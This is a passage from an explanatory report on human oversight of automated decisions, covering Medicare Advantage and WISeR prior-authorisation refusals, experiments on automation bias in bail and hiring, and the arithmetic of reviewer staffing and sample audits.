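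In February 2025 the federal court dismissed several of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because the company's policy documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### What happens to a thousand refusals

The best figures on appeals are for prior authorisation, which requires an insurer to approve a treatment before it takes place. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent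 of those they reconsidered.

About 115 of every 1,000 refusals led to an appeal. The insurer reversed 93 of those refusals and upheld 22. The other 885 stood without an appeal.

Appeal rates vary widely across American health insurance:

| Refusals | Appealed, per 1,000 | Reversed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurers in federal data, 2021 | About 2 | Not reported |
| PxDx, by Cigna's own estimate | 50 | Not reported |
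| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 64 | 18 |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 115 | 93 |

The first row comes from PBS News Hour, which reported more than 49 million refusals. Its appeal rate matches the 0.2 percent in the nH Predict lawsuit, but KFF's data suggest that this rate is much too low for Medicare Advantage. The lawsuit's alleged reversal rate of 90 percent is more plausible, since KFF found rates from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene. However, insurers don't have to report results by type of service, so KFF can't say how often appeals over nursing home care succeed.

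### Why the reversal rate can't be applied to everyone

If 80.7 percent of the 885 unappealed refusals were also wrong, that would add 714, for a total of 807 wrong refusals in every 1,000. ProPublica reports that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers made a cautious version of this argument in a letter to Cigna. She wrote that if the reversal rate of about 80 percent for prior authorisation was any guide to PxDx, patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered.

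The calculation assumes that unappealed cases are as strong as appealed ones. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the patient's records are strong, or when they notice that somebody forgot to attach a scan. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked the right documents. A doctor who sees that a request doesn't meet the rules may drop it and try another treatment. These choices would make the unappealed cases weaker.

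But some people with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill, don't understand the letter, or decide to pay the bill themselves. The appeal figures can't show how many people do this. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake and every upheld refusal was right, the number of wrong refusals per 1,000 could be anywhere from 93 (if all 885 unappealed refusals were right) to 978 (if all 885 were wrong).

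A sample audit can narrow this range. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published one based on refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during a week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 percent of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That would be 130 in every 1,000, many more than appeals now correct but far fewer than 807. The comparison is rough because the audit is older than KFF's figures and an appeal can succeed on documents that were not in the original file. But it is good evidence that most unappealed refusals were not mistakes of the kind the auditors looked for.

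Reversal rates also depend on what a doctor can do about a refusal besides appeal. In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for treatment directly, only 28.7 percent of appeals over prior authorisation succeeded in 2022. Doctors there can resubmit a refused request with the missing paperwork, so many easily corrected refusals probably never reach an appeal. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first decisions were better.

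### Who may refuse under WISeR

Traditional Medicare has mostly let doctors treat patients without asking permission first. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year test of wider screening of treatment requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), six private contractors, one for each state, use artificial intelligence and their own clinicians to check requests against Medicare's coverage rules.

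WISeR covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), doctors can either ask for approval before treatment or treat the patient first, in which case Medicare holds the bill until the contractor has reviewed it. CMS expects an answer to a request within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

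Under Medicare's WISeR model, software may help assess every request, but a licensed clinician has to review each refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this requirement, a form of prior review, as a safeguard. Reviewing refusals makes sense because a mistaken refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a mistaken approval costs Medicare money. But the guide sets a deadline for the decision without setting a minimum time for the clinician's review.

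A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A formal appeal is harder, because the usual appeal rights apply only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim rejected. Somebody therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment to appeal.

### Paid to refuse

The contractors earn money only from refusals. Suppose a contractor refuses a treatment on which Medicare usually spends $1,000 in that area. CMS first subtracts the share of spending that its older checks already prevented, say 10 percent, which leaves $900. The contractor gets 25 percent of that, or $225. A poor quality score can reduce the payment by at most 10 percent, to $202.50.

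CMS argues that the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. A contractor is paid only once for each patient and service, bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, and loses the payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the programme.

These are real restraints, but a contractor loses payment only when someone challenges the refusal. If a contractor wrongly refuses 100 of these requests and doctors successfully resubmit 60, it still receives $9,000 for the other 40, minus its review costs. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against WISeR, reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

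The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected on different grounds. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), it concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect.

### What the first year's figures show

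CMS has released little of its own data. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that lawmakers complained they lacked comprehensive figures on the programme. Much of the available information comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

According to EFF, two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation schemes, reviewers refused 22.9 percent of requests in 2024, but those schemes cover other services. Some of Virtix's refusals may also have been for missing documents, so its high rate is a reason to audit the files but doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong.

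In Ohio, by contrast, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

Hanson describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS told Zyter, in Arizona, that it had learned no decision letters had gone out. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Even if that is true, a review is of little use to a patient whose doctor doesn't hear the result.

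The best evidence on the use of treatment comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the earlier level, and the other screened services by 19.5 percent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the programme showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

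Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also doesn't count refusals. Some patients were still waiting in June, and some doctors may have stopped offering the treatments. In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, an Oklahoma cattle farmer said he might go to Kansas in future to avoid the approval process. If a patient gives up before the doctor sends a request, there is no refusal to appeal. An audit of a sample of refusals would miss that patient too, just as South Africa's agency has no record of people who couldn't apply online.

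### When the approval comes too late

Van Terheyden had already had his blood test when Cigna refused to pay for it, so when Cigna later paid the bill, that mostly repaired the harm, apart from the months of letters. Under prior authorisation, patients often have to wait for approval before they can be treated, and approving the treatment later doesn't undo the delay.

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, presents a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that the hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. Neither source is neutral, since Cantwell opposes WISeR and the hospitals lose income because of it, but CMS's own letters describe serious delays in other states.

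One patient in Washington, a Vietnam veteran, had such severe back pain early in the year that he couldn't walk. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the contractor refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and that getting it approved took another four. The approval can look like a successful correction in the statistics, even though it came after seven weeks of pain. Many of the 93 reversals in every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals also came after a delay, during which the patients may have become worse.

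For Helen, the outcome depends partly on her savings. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and she can afford to stay in the nursing home, she loses money that the insurer can refund if she wins her appeal. If she can't afford it, she goes home without the daily therapy and may never walk properly again. If she wins an appeal two months later, the insurer might pay for more therapy, but the therapy may do less good by then.

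### Laws that require a clinician's decision

When Cigna's doctors were signing medical refusals in batches, many states already required a doctor to review them. One former executive told ProPublica that colleagues thought PxDx might be in a "legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, doubted that a review lasting seconds could satisfy that state's rules.

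Newer laws define the doctor's task more closely. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional refuse care on medical grounds. Software that insurers use for these decisions must take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds individually and exercise independent judgment.

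Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Another rule, for coverage from 2024, bars these insurers from using stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does.

There is little evidence that any of these rules changed outcomes. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.4 percent of requests in 2022, 6.4 percent in 2023 and 7.7 percent in 2024, the first year of the rule on criteria. They reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed refusals each year from 2019 to 2024. If the new rule had made first decisions much more careful, insurers might have reversed a smaller share. But insurers also changed which services needed approval during those years, so the figures can't isolate the rule's effect. The figures also end before the California and Arizona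 laws began, and state insurance law largely doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage.

WISeR, a more recent example, has required a clinician's review from the start. In its first months, one contractor refused most requests, and another planned to approve all of them until its software was ready. Critics cited by TechTarget expect busy clinicians to show automation bias, which researchers have also studied in experiments. EFF argues that the safeguard depends on reviewers having enough time and the authority to override a recommendation.

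Since 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to publish the shares of requests they approve, refuse, and approve after an appeal. This will make insurers easier to compare, but the appeal figure will have the same selection problem as KFF's data. The insurers don't have to report how long a clinician spends on each refusal or how often clinicians reject the software's recommendation.

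## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

Even if Medicare Advantage insurers reported how often their clinicians reject the software's recommendations, that wouldn't show whether the clinicians reject the right ones. In an experiment, researchers can control the advice people see and check their decisions against known outcomes. The experiments so far suggest that advice from a good algorithm improves people's decisions, but that people are poor at telling when the algorithm is wrong. They do better when they have information the algorithm lacks.

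### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen require that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They are based on the assumption that a person can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but none requires an agency to test that assumption before it starts using the system.

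Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, but that policymakers still treat human oversight as a reason to allow systems they would otherwise distrust. He concludes that the policies make faulty systems easier to adopt without making them safer, and that they shift blame to junior staff, who have little control over the systems' design.

One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases, but let judges consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because courts have no reason to use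 a score that never changes a sentence, and the court's worries still apply if it does.

He also describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The second premise is harder to test than the first. Officials and courts cite human oversight when they defend a system, but this doesn't show that they would have given up the system if nobody had been available to oversee it.

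### Predicting what defendants will do

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran an early experiment with 554 people recruited online. Judges in many American courts see a risk score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Green and Chen trained a model to produce similar scores, using the records of defendants whom courts had released. The model used each defendant's age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions, and earlier failures to appear in court.

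Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. About 250 people worked alone, and about 300 also saw the model's estimate. The researchers knew whether each defendant had missed court or been arrested again, and they paid people more for accurate estimates.

Carl, an invented defendant, has several past arrests. The model estimates his risk at 30 percent. A participant notices the arrests and raises the estimate to 50 percent, although the model's estimate already accounts for them. Carl then appears in court and is not arrested again. The score is 1 minus the square of the error, so the model gets 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and the participant gets 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

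| | People alone | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

A false positive is a defendant who is estimated to be high risk, using a 50 percent cut-off, but who breaks no conditions after release. Seeing the model's estimate made these mistakes clearly less common. But people changed the estimate 59 percent of the time, and their changes tended to make it worse. Of the people who saw the model's estimates, 24 percent scored better than the model over their 25 cases and 64 percent scored worse. The answers were percentages, so no single estimate was simply right or wrong, and the study couldn't measure how often people accepted a wrong one.

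None of the scores is impressive. About 30 percent of the released defendants in the full data broke the conditions of their release. If the 500 defendants in the experiment were typical, someone who answered "30 percent" for every defendant would have scored about 0.79, roughly the same as people who read the profiles and saw the model's advice.

The participants also introduced a racial disparity. They raised the model's estimate for 30 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white ones. Differences in criminal records seem to explain this gap, so participants may have counted past arrests twice, as in Carl's case. But race also directly affected how much influence the model had. When it gave a higher risk than people working alone did, it moved participants' estimates about 26 percent more for black defendants than for white ones.

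People who were more confident in their predictions did worse. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were not clearly related to how accurate it had been on their cases, though 25 cases are not many to judge a model by.

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant must weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) studied whether a risk score changes how people weigh the two. According to Green, such scores lead people to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, without realising it. Even a perfectly accurate score could have this effect, so it is a different problem from accepting a wrong score.

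### Choosing applicants with biased advice

In a European Commission Joint Research Centre study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Each participant made twelve choices. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

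One group chose without help. Another got advice from a trained model that ignored gender and nationality. The third group's model used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

The warning and the explanations did not make people more cautious with the discriminatory model than with the fair one. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues reports that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. This figure doesn't show how often individual recommendations were wrong, because a discriminatory model can still pick the more productive applicant.

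The professionals didn't defer much to the software. With two applicants to choose from, someone picking at random would agree with its advice half the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still affected who was chosen. People choosing without the software tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but the preference about nationality remained.

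This helps reconcile two descriptions of the experiment by the Commission's policy lab. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. People can reject nearly half of a system's advice and still let its bias through if they reject the wrong recommendations.

Participants also had little incentive to look for discrimination, because the researchers paid them for picking productive applicants. The 13 who took part in interviews and workshops said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice, and feedback on how earlier decisions had turned out.

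An American experiment found much more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 jobs with recommendations that appeared to come from a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers simulated the recommendations so they could vary the amount of racial bias. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, so merit could not explain a strong preference for any one group.

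HR Dive reports that people who worked with the most biased recommendations made choices only slightly less biased than those recommendations. Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless the bias was obvious.

The design may partly explain why these participants deferred more than the European professionals. When two applicants are equally good, neither choice is a mistake, so a reviewer has no reason to override any single recommendation. The bias shows only across many recommendations, which nearly always favour white men. A sample audit can reveal this pattern, which a careful reviewer probably can't detect from one pair of résumés.

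### What recruiters, police and judges do at work

In its recruitment case study of British employers, the ICO often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

The ICO's findings show that a manager can neglect candidates without actively agreeing with a wrong score. The ICO does not give a rate, so we can't tell how many suitable people the managers missed. Participants in the experiments had to choose between the applicants on the screen, but a manager with 400 applications and ten interview places can stop reading once she has found ten good people.

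The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO also describes how a recruiter can use a ranking properly, by going through every candidate's score and answers and considering other evidence, such as a CV, before deciding.

Police and judges have made opposite errors. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Many American judges, by contrast, override recommendations to release defendants. According to Green and Chen, Kentucky began requiring courts to consult a risk tool in 2011. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 percent of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back.

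Green counts such overrides as harmful because they keep more people in jail. That conclusion depends partly on how much risk a court should accept, which an accuracy test can't determine. The London figure is better evidence that people misjudge a system, because whether a face matches is a question of fact.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, such as when a reviewer leaves a fraudulent claim alone because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice although other evidence contradicts it. Ruth's reviewer would make this error by stopping her rent money without noticing that the two records have different addresses.

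Reviewers miss errors partly because checking a decision can be harder than making it. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Staff may also lose skills they no longer practise. Green adds that people can feel less responsible for a decision when a machine has done part of the work.

People can also trust an algorithm too little. They tend to forgive another person's mistake more readily than an algorithm's, so one visible error may lead them to reject a lot of good advice. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some commission errors but cause more wrong overrides, so reviewers need to know which outputs to doubt.

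Green cites several experiments, including one in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), in which explanations did not help people make better use of an algorithm's predictions. Some studies found that explanations increased people's trust even when the advice was wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. This may be because a list of reasons makes an answer look more careful without giving the reader an independent way to check it.

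Training appears to reduce some forms of automation bias. But Parasuraman and Manzey, whose work Green relies on, found that the bias persisted even when people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

### When a reviewer improves on the system

Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred experiments provides the most useful evidence for the other side. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's main results. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI outperformed people, but raised it where the AI did not.

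*Humanwashing* suggests that better models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes, but the comparison is between the joint result and the better of the person and the model working alone. A stronger model can improve the joint result and still leave it further below what the model achieves alone. In Green and Chen's experiment, people predicted better with the model than without it, but the model alone did better still. A court that already relies on judges could therefore improve its decisions by giving them a good score, while an agency that already relies on an accurate model may make worse decisions if it adds a reviewer who sees the same data.

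Many of the systems in the British and Australian cases were much less reliable than a competent official with the right records. HMRC's experienced staff checked payroll records in the pilot, so they didn't need to judge how convincing the travel data looked. A monthly wage from a British employer was separate evidence. A call to Daniel's employer would have given an Australian official the same kind of evidence.

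Green acknowledges an example from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports about a family to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The staff handled the reports themselves, so they may have known things that the score did not reflect. The case shows that officials sometimes catch errors in real work, though many other results are less favourable.

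Independent information is less useful if the reviewer has already accepted the system's answer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about software security, uses probability to show why. Let *b* be the chance that the system makes an error on a given case and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses such an error. The share of cases with an undetected error is then

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

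The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors in the cases the system gets wrong. Suppose a system wrongly stops 5,000 payments out of 100,000, and a reviewer misses 20 percent of errors in general. If the system's mistakes are no harder to spot than others, she misses 1,000 of them, or 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent of all cases. If she reads the system's verdict first and it sways her, she might miss 60 percent of its mistakes, or 3 percent of all cases, which would leave 3,000 people without their money. The covariance is the difference between the two rates, 2 percent of all cases.

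Agencies can reduce this influence by asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's. Green cites two studies in which this helped, one of them by Green and Chen. Reviewers' errors would still correlate somewhat with the system's, because a few cases are hard for both. For example, a tired official could mix up two women with the same surname and date of birth, and so could a database. Reviewers would also have to do nearly all the work that the software was meant to save.

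An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by putting files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many they find, making sure that no real person's payment depends on the answer. Ghanem proposes comparing this result with the share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses. In the example, the ratio is 60 to 20, or three, which would suggest that the reviewer tends to miss the same things as the system.

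Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, especially where real mistakes are so rare that a reviewer can go for days without seeing one. But Ghanem recommends them as a measurement, and showing that they improve attention would need a separate experiment. Staff might instead learn to recognize the planted files.

Reviewers also need enough time. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. That allowed less than 15 seconds for each answer, though still far more than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. Many participants tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly, or concentrating on borderline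 cases.

The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so they can't show that the selective approach works better. That approach also requires knowing where the system is weak. HMRC's reviewers might have concentrated on families who flew from Belfast if anyone had told them about the bus from Dublin. Students whose work looks easy to mark could lose out if the AI makes mistakes on that work too.

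### What the experiments leave out

Laboratory tasks probably make review look easier than it is in some respects. Green and Chen's participants typically finished in about 12 minutes, and the researchers paid them to be accurate. Officials, like the advisers in Poland's job centres, may review files all day with a target to meet and a manager who dislikes overrides. Nobody in the experiments had to justify an override to a superior or deal with the consequences if it was wrong.

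The experiments can also make reviewers look less capable than they are. Participants saw a short profile and could not ask for a document, call an employer or talk to the defendant. Most participants in the pretrial study had never done work like a judge's. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited professionals but asked them to predict how well strangers would do at arithmetic, which is a different task from deciding whether to hire a nurse or approve a mortgage.

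These experiments are also mostly evidence about prior review. Green extends his scepticism to review on request, partly because people are bad at evaluating algorithms. That argument seems weaker here, because when Ruth objects, she can send a letter from her employer, which gives the reviewer evidence that the system never had. Green's other objection, that such review depends on the harmed person asking for it and can come too late, is much stronger.

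Even a realistic experiment can't give an error rate for reviewers that applies everywhere, because the rate depends on which mistakes the system makes and which records the official can open. An official may catch obvious surname mix-ups but miss a bias that appears only across thousands of files.

### Testing the reviewers before using the system

Green proposes that before adopting a system for serious decisions, an agency should have to show that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. If the agency can't show that oversight works, it shouldn't count oversight as a safeguard. Green does not want to remove people and let the software decide alone.

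The right division of labour between people and software would depend on the decision. Software could handle most of the work where the rules leave little room for judgment and tests show it is reliable. People should decide alone where a case requires a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy. For cases in between, Green would leave decisions to people unless experiments show that adding the algorithm helps.

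He suggests testing the arrangement first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the staff who will use it. After launch, the agency should record overrides and check them for problems such as racial disparities. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's written case. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology, following a public discussion.

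All this would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, and a small agency may struggle to run proper experiments. Some uncertainty would remain because staff can become less careful after years of routine work. But the burden seems reasonable for a system that can stop thousands of people's income, and the agency can test its reviewers much more easily than Ruth can discover that they never opened her file.

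Publishing an honest description of the method might have made more difference to Robodebt than an internal test, because the department had already gone ahead despite legal warnings. Outsiders could have worked out from the description that the method would charge people like Daniel for money they didn't owe.

HMRC changed its payroll check after the pilot, which suggests that approving a process before launch is not enough. HMRC would have learned little from counting overrides, because its staff no longer had the evidence that would have led them to override anything. An agency that changes the reviewers, or the records they see, needs to test the review again.

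## How many decisions people can review: the arithmetic, and the case of online platforms

Even a reviewer who is good at catching errors can read only a limited number of files a day. If each reviewer reads about 60, an agency needs about 17 people to review 1,000 decisions a day and nearly 17,000 to review a million. Online platforms in the European Union report about 21 million decisions a day, and users ask for a review of roughly one in a hundred or fewer.

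### How many reviewers it takes

The staff needed for prior review follow from three numbers:

reviewers = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day.

Suppose a proper review takes five minutes, and a reviewer has 300 minutes a day for reviews after meetings, breaks and training. (These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) For 1,000 decisions a day, the agency needs 1,000 × 5 ÷ 300 = 16.7, or 17 reviewers. For a million, it needs 16,667. If the software runs every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the agency has to employ about 1.66 times as many people, or roughly 27,700 for a million decisions a day.

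An agency that can't hire enough reviewers may shorten each review. If the volume rises from 1,000 to a million decisions a day and the agency keeps its 17 reviewers, they have 0.3 seconds for each decision. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per decision, and at that speed 67 people could sign a million a day.

If the agency insists on five minutes per file, its 17 reviewers can handle 1,020 files a day. If 1,100 arrive each day, the queue grows by 80 a day and reaches 17,600 after 220 working days. Two extra reviewers would then raise capacity to 1,140 files a day, but the queue would shrink by only 40 a day and take 440 working days, or two years, to clear. A small shortage of staff can therefore cause delays long after the agency has fixed it. The Dutch queue of fifteen years came from a much larger shortage.

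### When reviewing every decision adds mistakes

Even with enough staff, prior review can increase the number of mistakes. Let *e* be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right decisions that they wrongly override. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*).

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss and the second is the errors they introduce. If both kinds of error count equally, review helps only if the total is below *e*, which simplifies to

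*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose an agency's system stops 100,000 payments and 2 percent of the stops are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the wrong stops and mistakenly override 2 percent of the correct ones. They fix 1,000 of the 2,000 wrong stops, but they also restart 1,960 of the 98,000 payments that the system was right to stop. Counting the 1,000 wrong stops they missed, the agency ends up with 2,960 mistakes instead of 2,000.

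These reviewers leave 98 percent of the right decisions alone, but there are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of false alarms adds many mistakes. Solving the inequality for *e* shows that review helps only if the system's error rate is above *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), which is 3.8 percent for these reviewers. If the system were wrong 10 percent of the time, the reviewers would fix 5,000 mistakes and add 1,800.

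A more accurate system therefore needs more careful reviewers. If the system is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases and reviewers catch half of those errors, they will add more errors than they remove if they wrongly override more than about one in 400 correct decisions.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will probably raise both *c* and *f*, but giving them better evidence, such as the payroll records HMRC's staff checked in the pilot, can raise *c* without raising *f*. An agency would have to measure its own *c* and *f* with planted files, because catch rates from experiments don't carry over to other tasks.

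### When one mistake costs more than the other

Stopping Ruth's rent money by mistake does more harm than paying somebody else for an extra month. Let *K* be the cost of a wrongful stop and *L* the cost of wrongly restarting a payment. Review then helps if

*c* × *e* × *K* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *L*.

For the reviewers above, *K* has to be at least 1.96 times *L*. Suppose a wrongful stop costs a claimant £3,000 on average in debt, lost housing and distress, and a payment that a reviewer wrongly restarts costs £640 a month until the next check two months later, or £1,280 in total. Correcting 1,000 errors then saves £3 million, while the 1,960 errors that the reviewers add cost about £2.5 million. The review also takes about 8,300 hours, which cost £208,000 at £25 an hour. Review is still worthwhile, but only just. If the next check came after three months, the added errors would cost nearly £3.8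 million and the agency would do better without the review.

The £3,000 is the hardest number to estimate because most of the harm does not appear in the agency's accounts. An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore tend to undervalue review.

WISeR requires a clinician to check refusals but not approvals, on the assumption that a wrongful refusal is the worse mistake. In content moderation, a wrongful removal is sometimes the lesser mistake. Wrongly restoring a video of child abuse is much worse than wrongly removing a holiday video, so a platform could reasonably let software remove suspected abuse before anyone reviews the decision.

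### What 150 files can show

An agency needs far fewer people to find out whether its system makes mistakes. If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 150 files has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one wrong decision. That chance is practically the same for 100,000 decisions as for a billion, because it depends on the number of files sampled and hardly at all on their share of the total. At five minutes per file, one person can review 150 files in two and a half days, working five hours a day. For other error rates, dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the sample needed for the same chance, so an error rate of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 files.

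This partly answers a complaint in Matthew Arthurs's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece in Insurance Thought Leadership. He imagines an insurer whose decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a week while the share that staff check falls from 10 to 5 percent, and he regards this as weaker oversight. But staff would check 250 files a week instead of 100, so the insurer would know its error rate more precisely. He is right that more decisions would go unchecked, 4,750 a week instead of 900.

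Finding one error is also much easier than measuring how many there are. If auditors find three errors in 150 files, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 5.7 percent. Auditors also miss errors, and if they recognise only half of those in the files they review, their chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 78 percent.

Most importantly, the audit corrects mistakes only in the files it samples. If a system makes a million decisions a day and 2 percent are wrong, it makes 20,000 mistakes daily, and an audit of 150 files would typically find three of them.

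### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform to give reasons when it removes a post, delists a product or suspends an account. The user can complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Both are forms of review on request.

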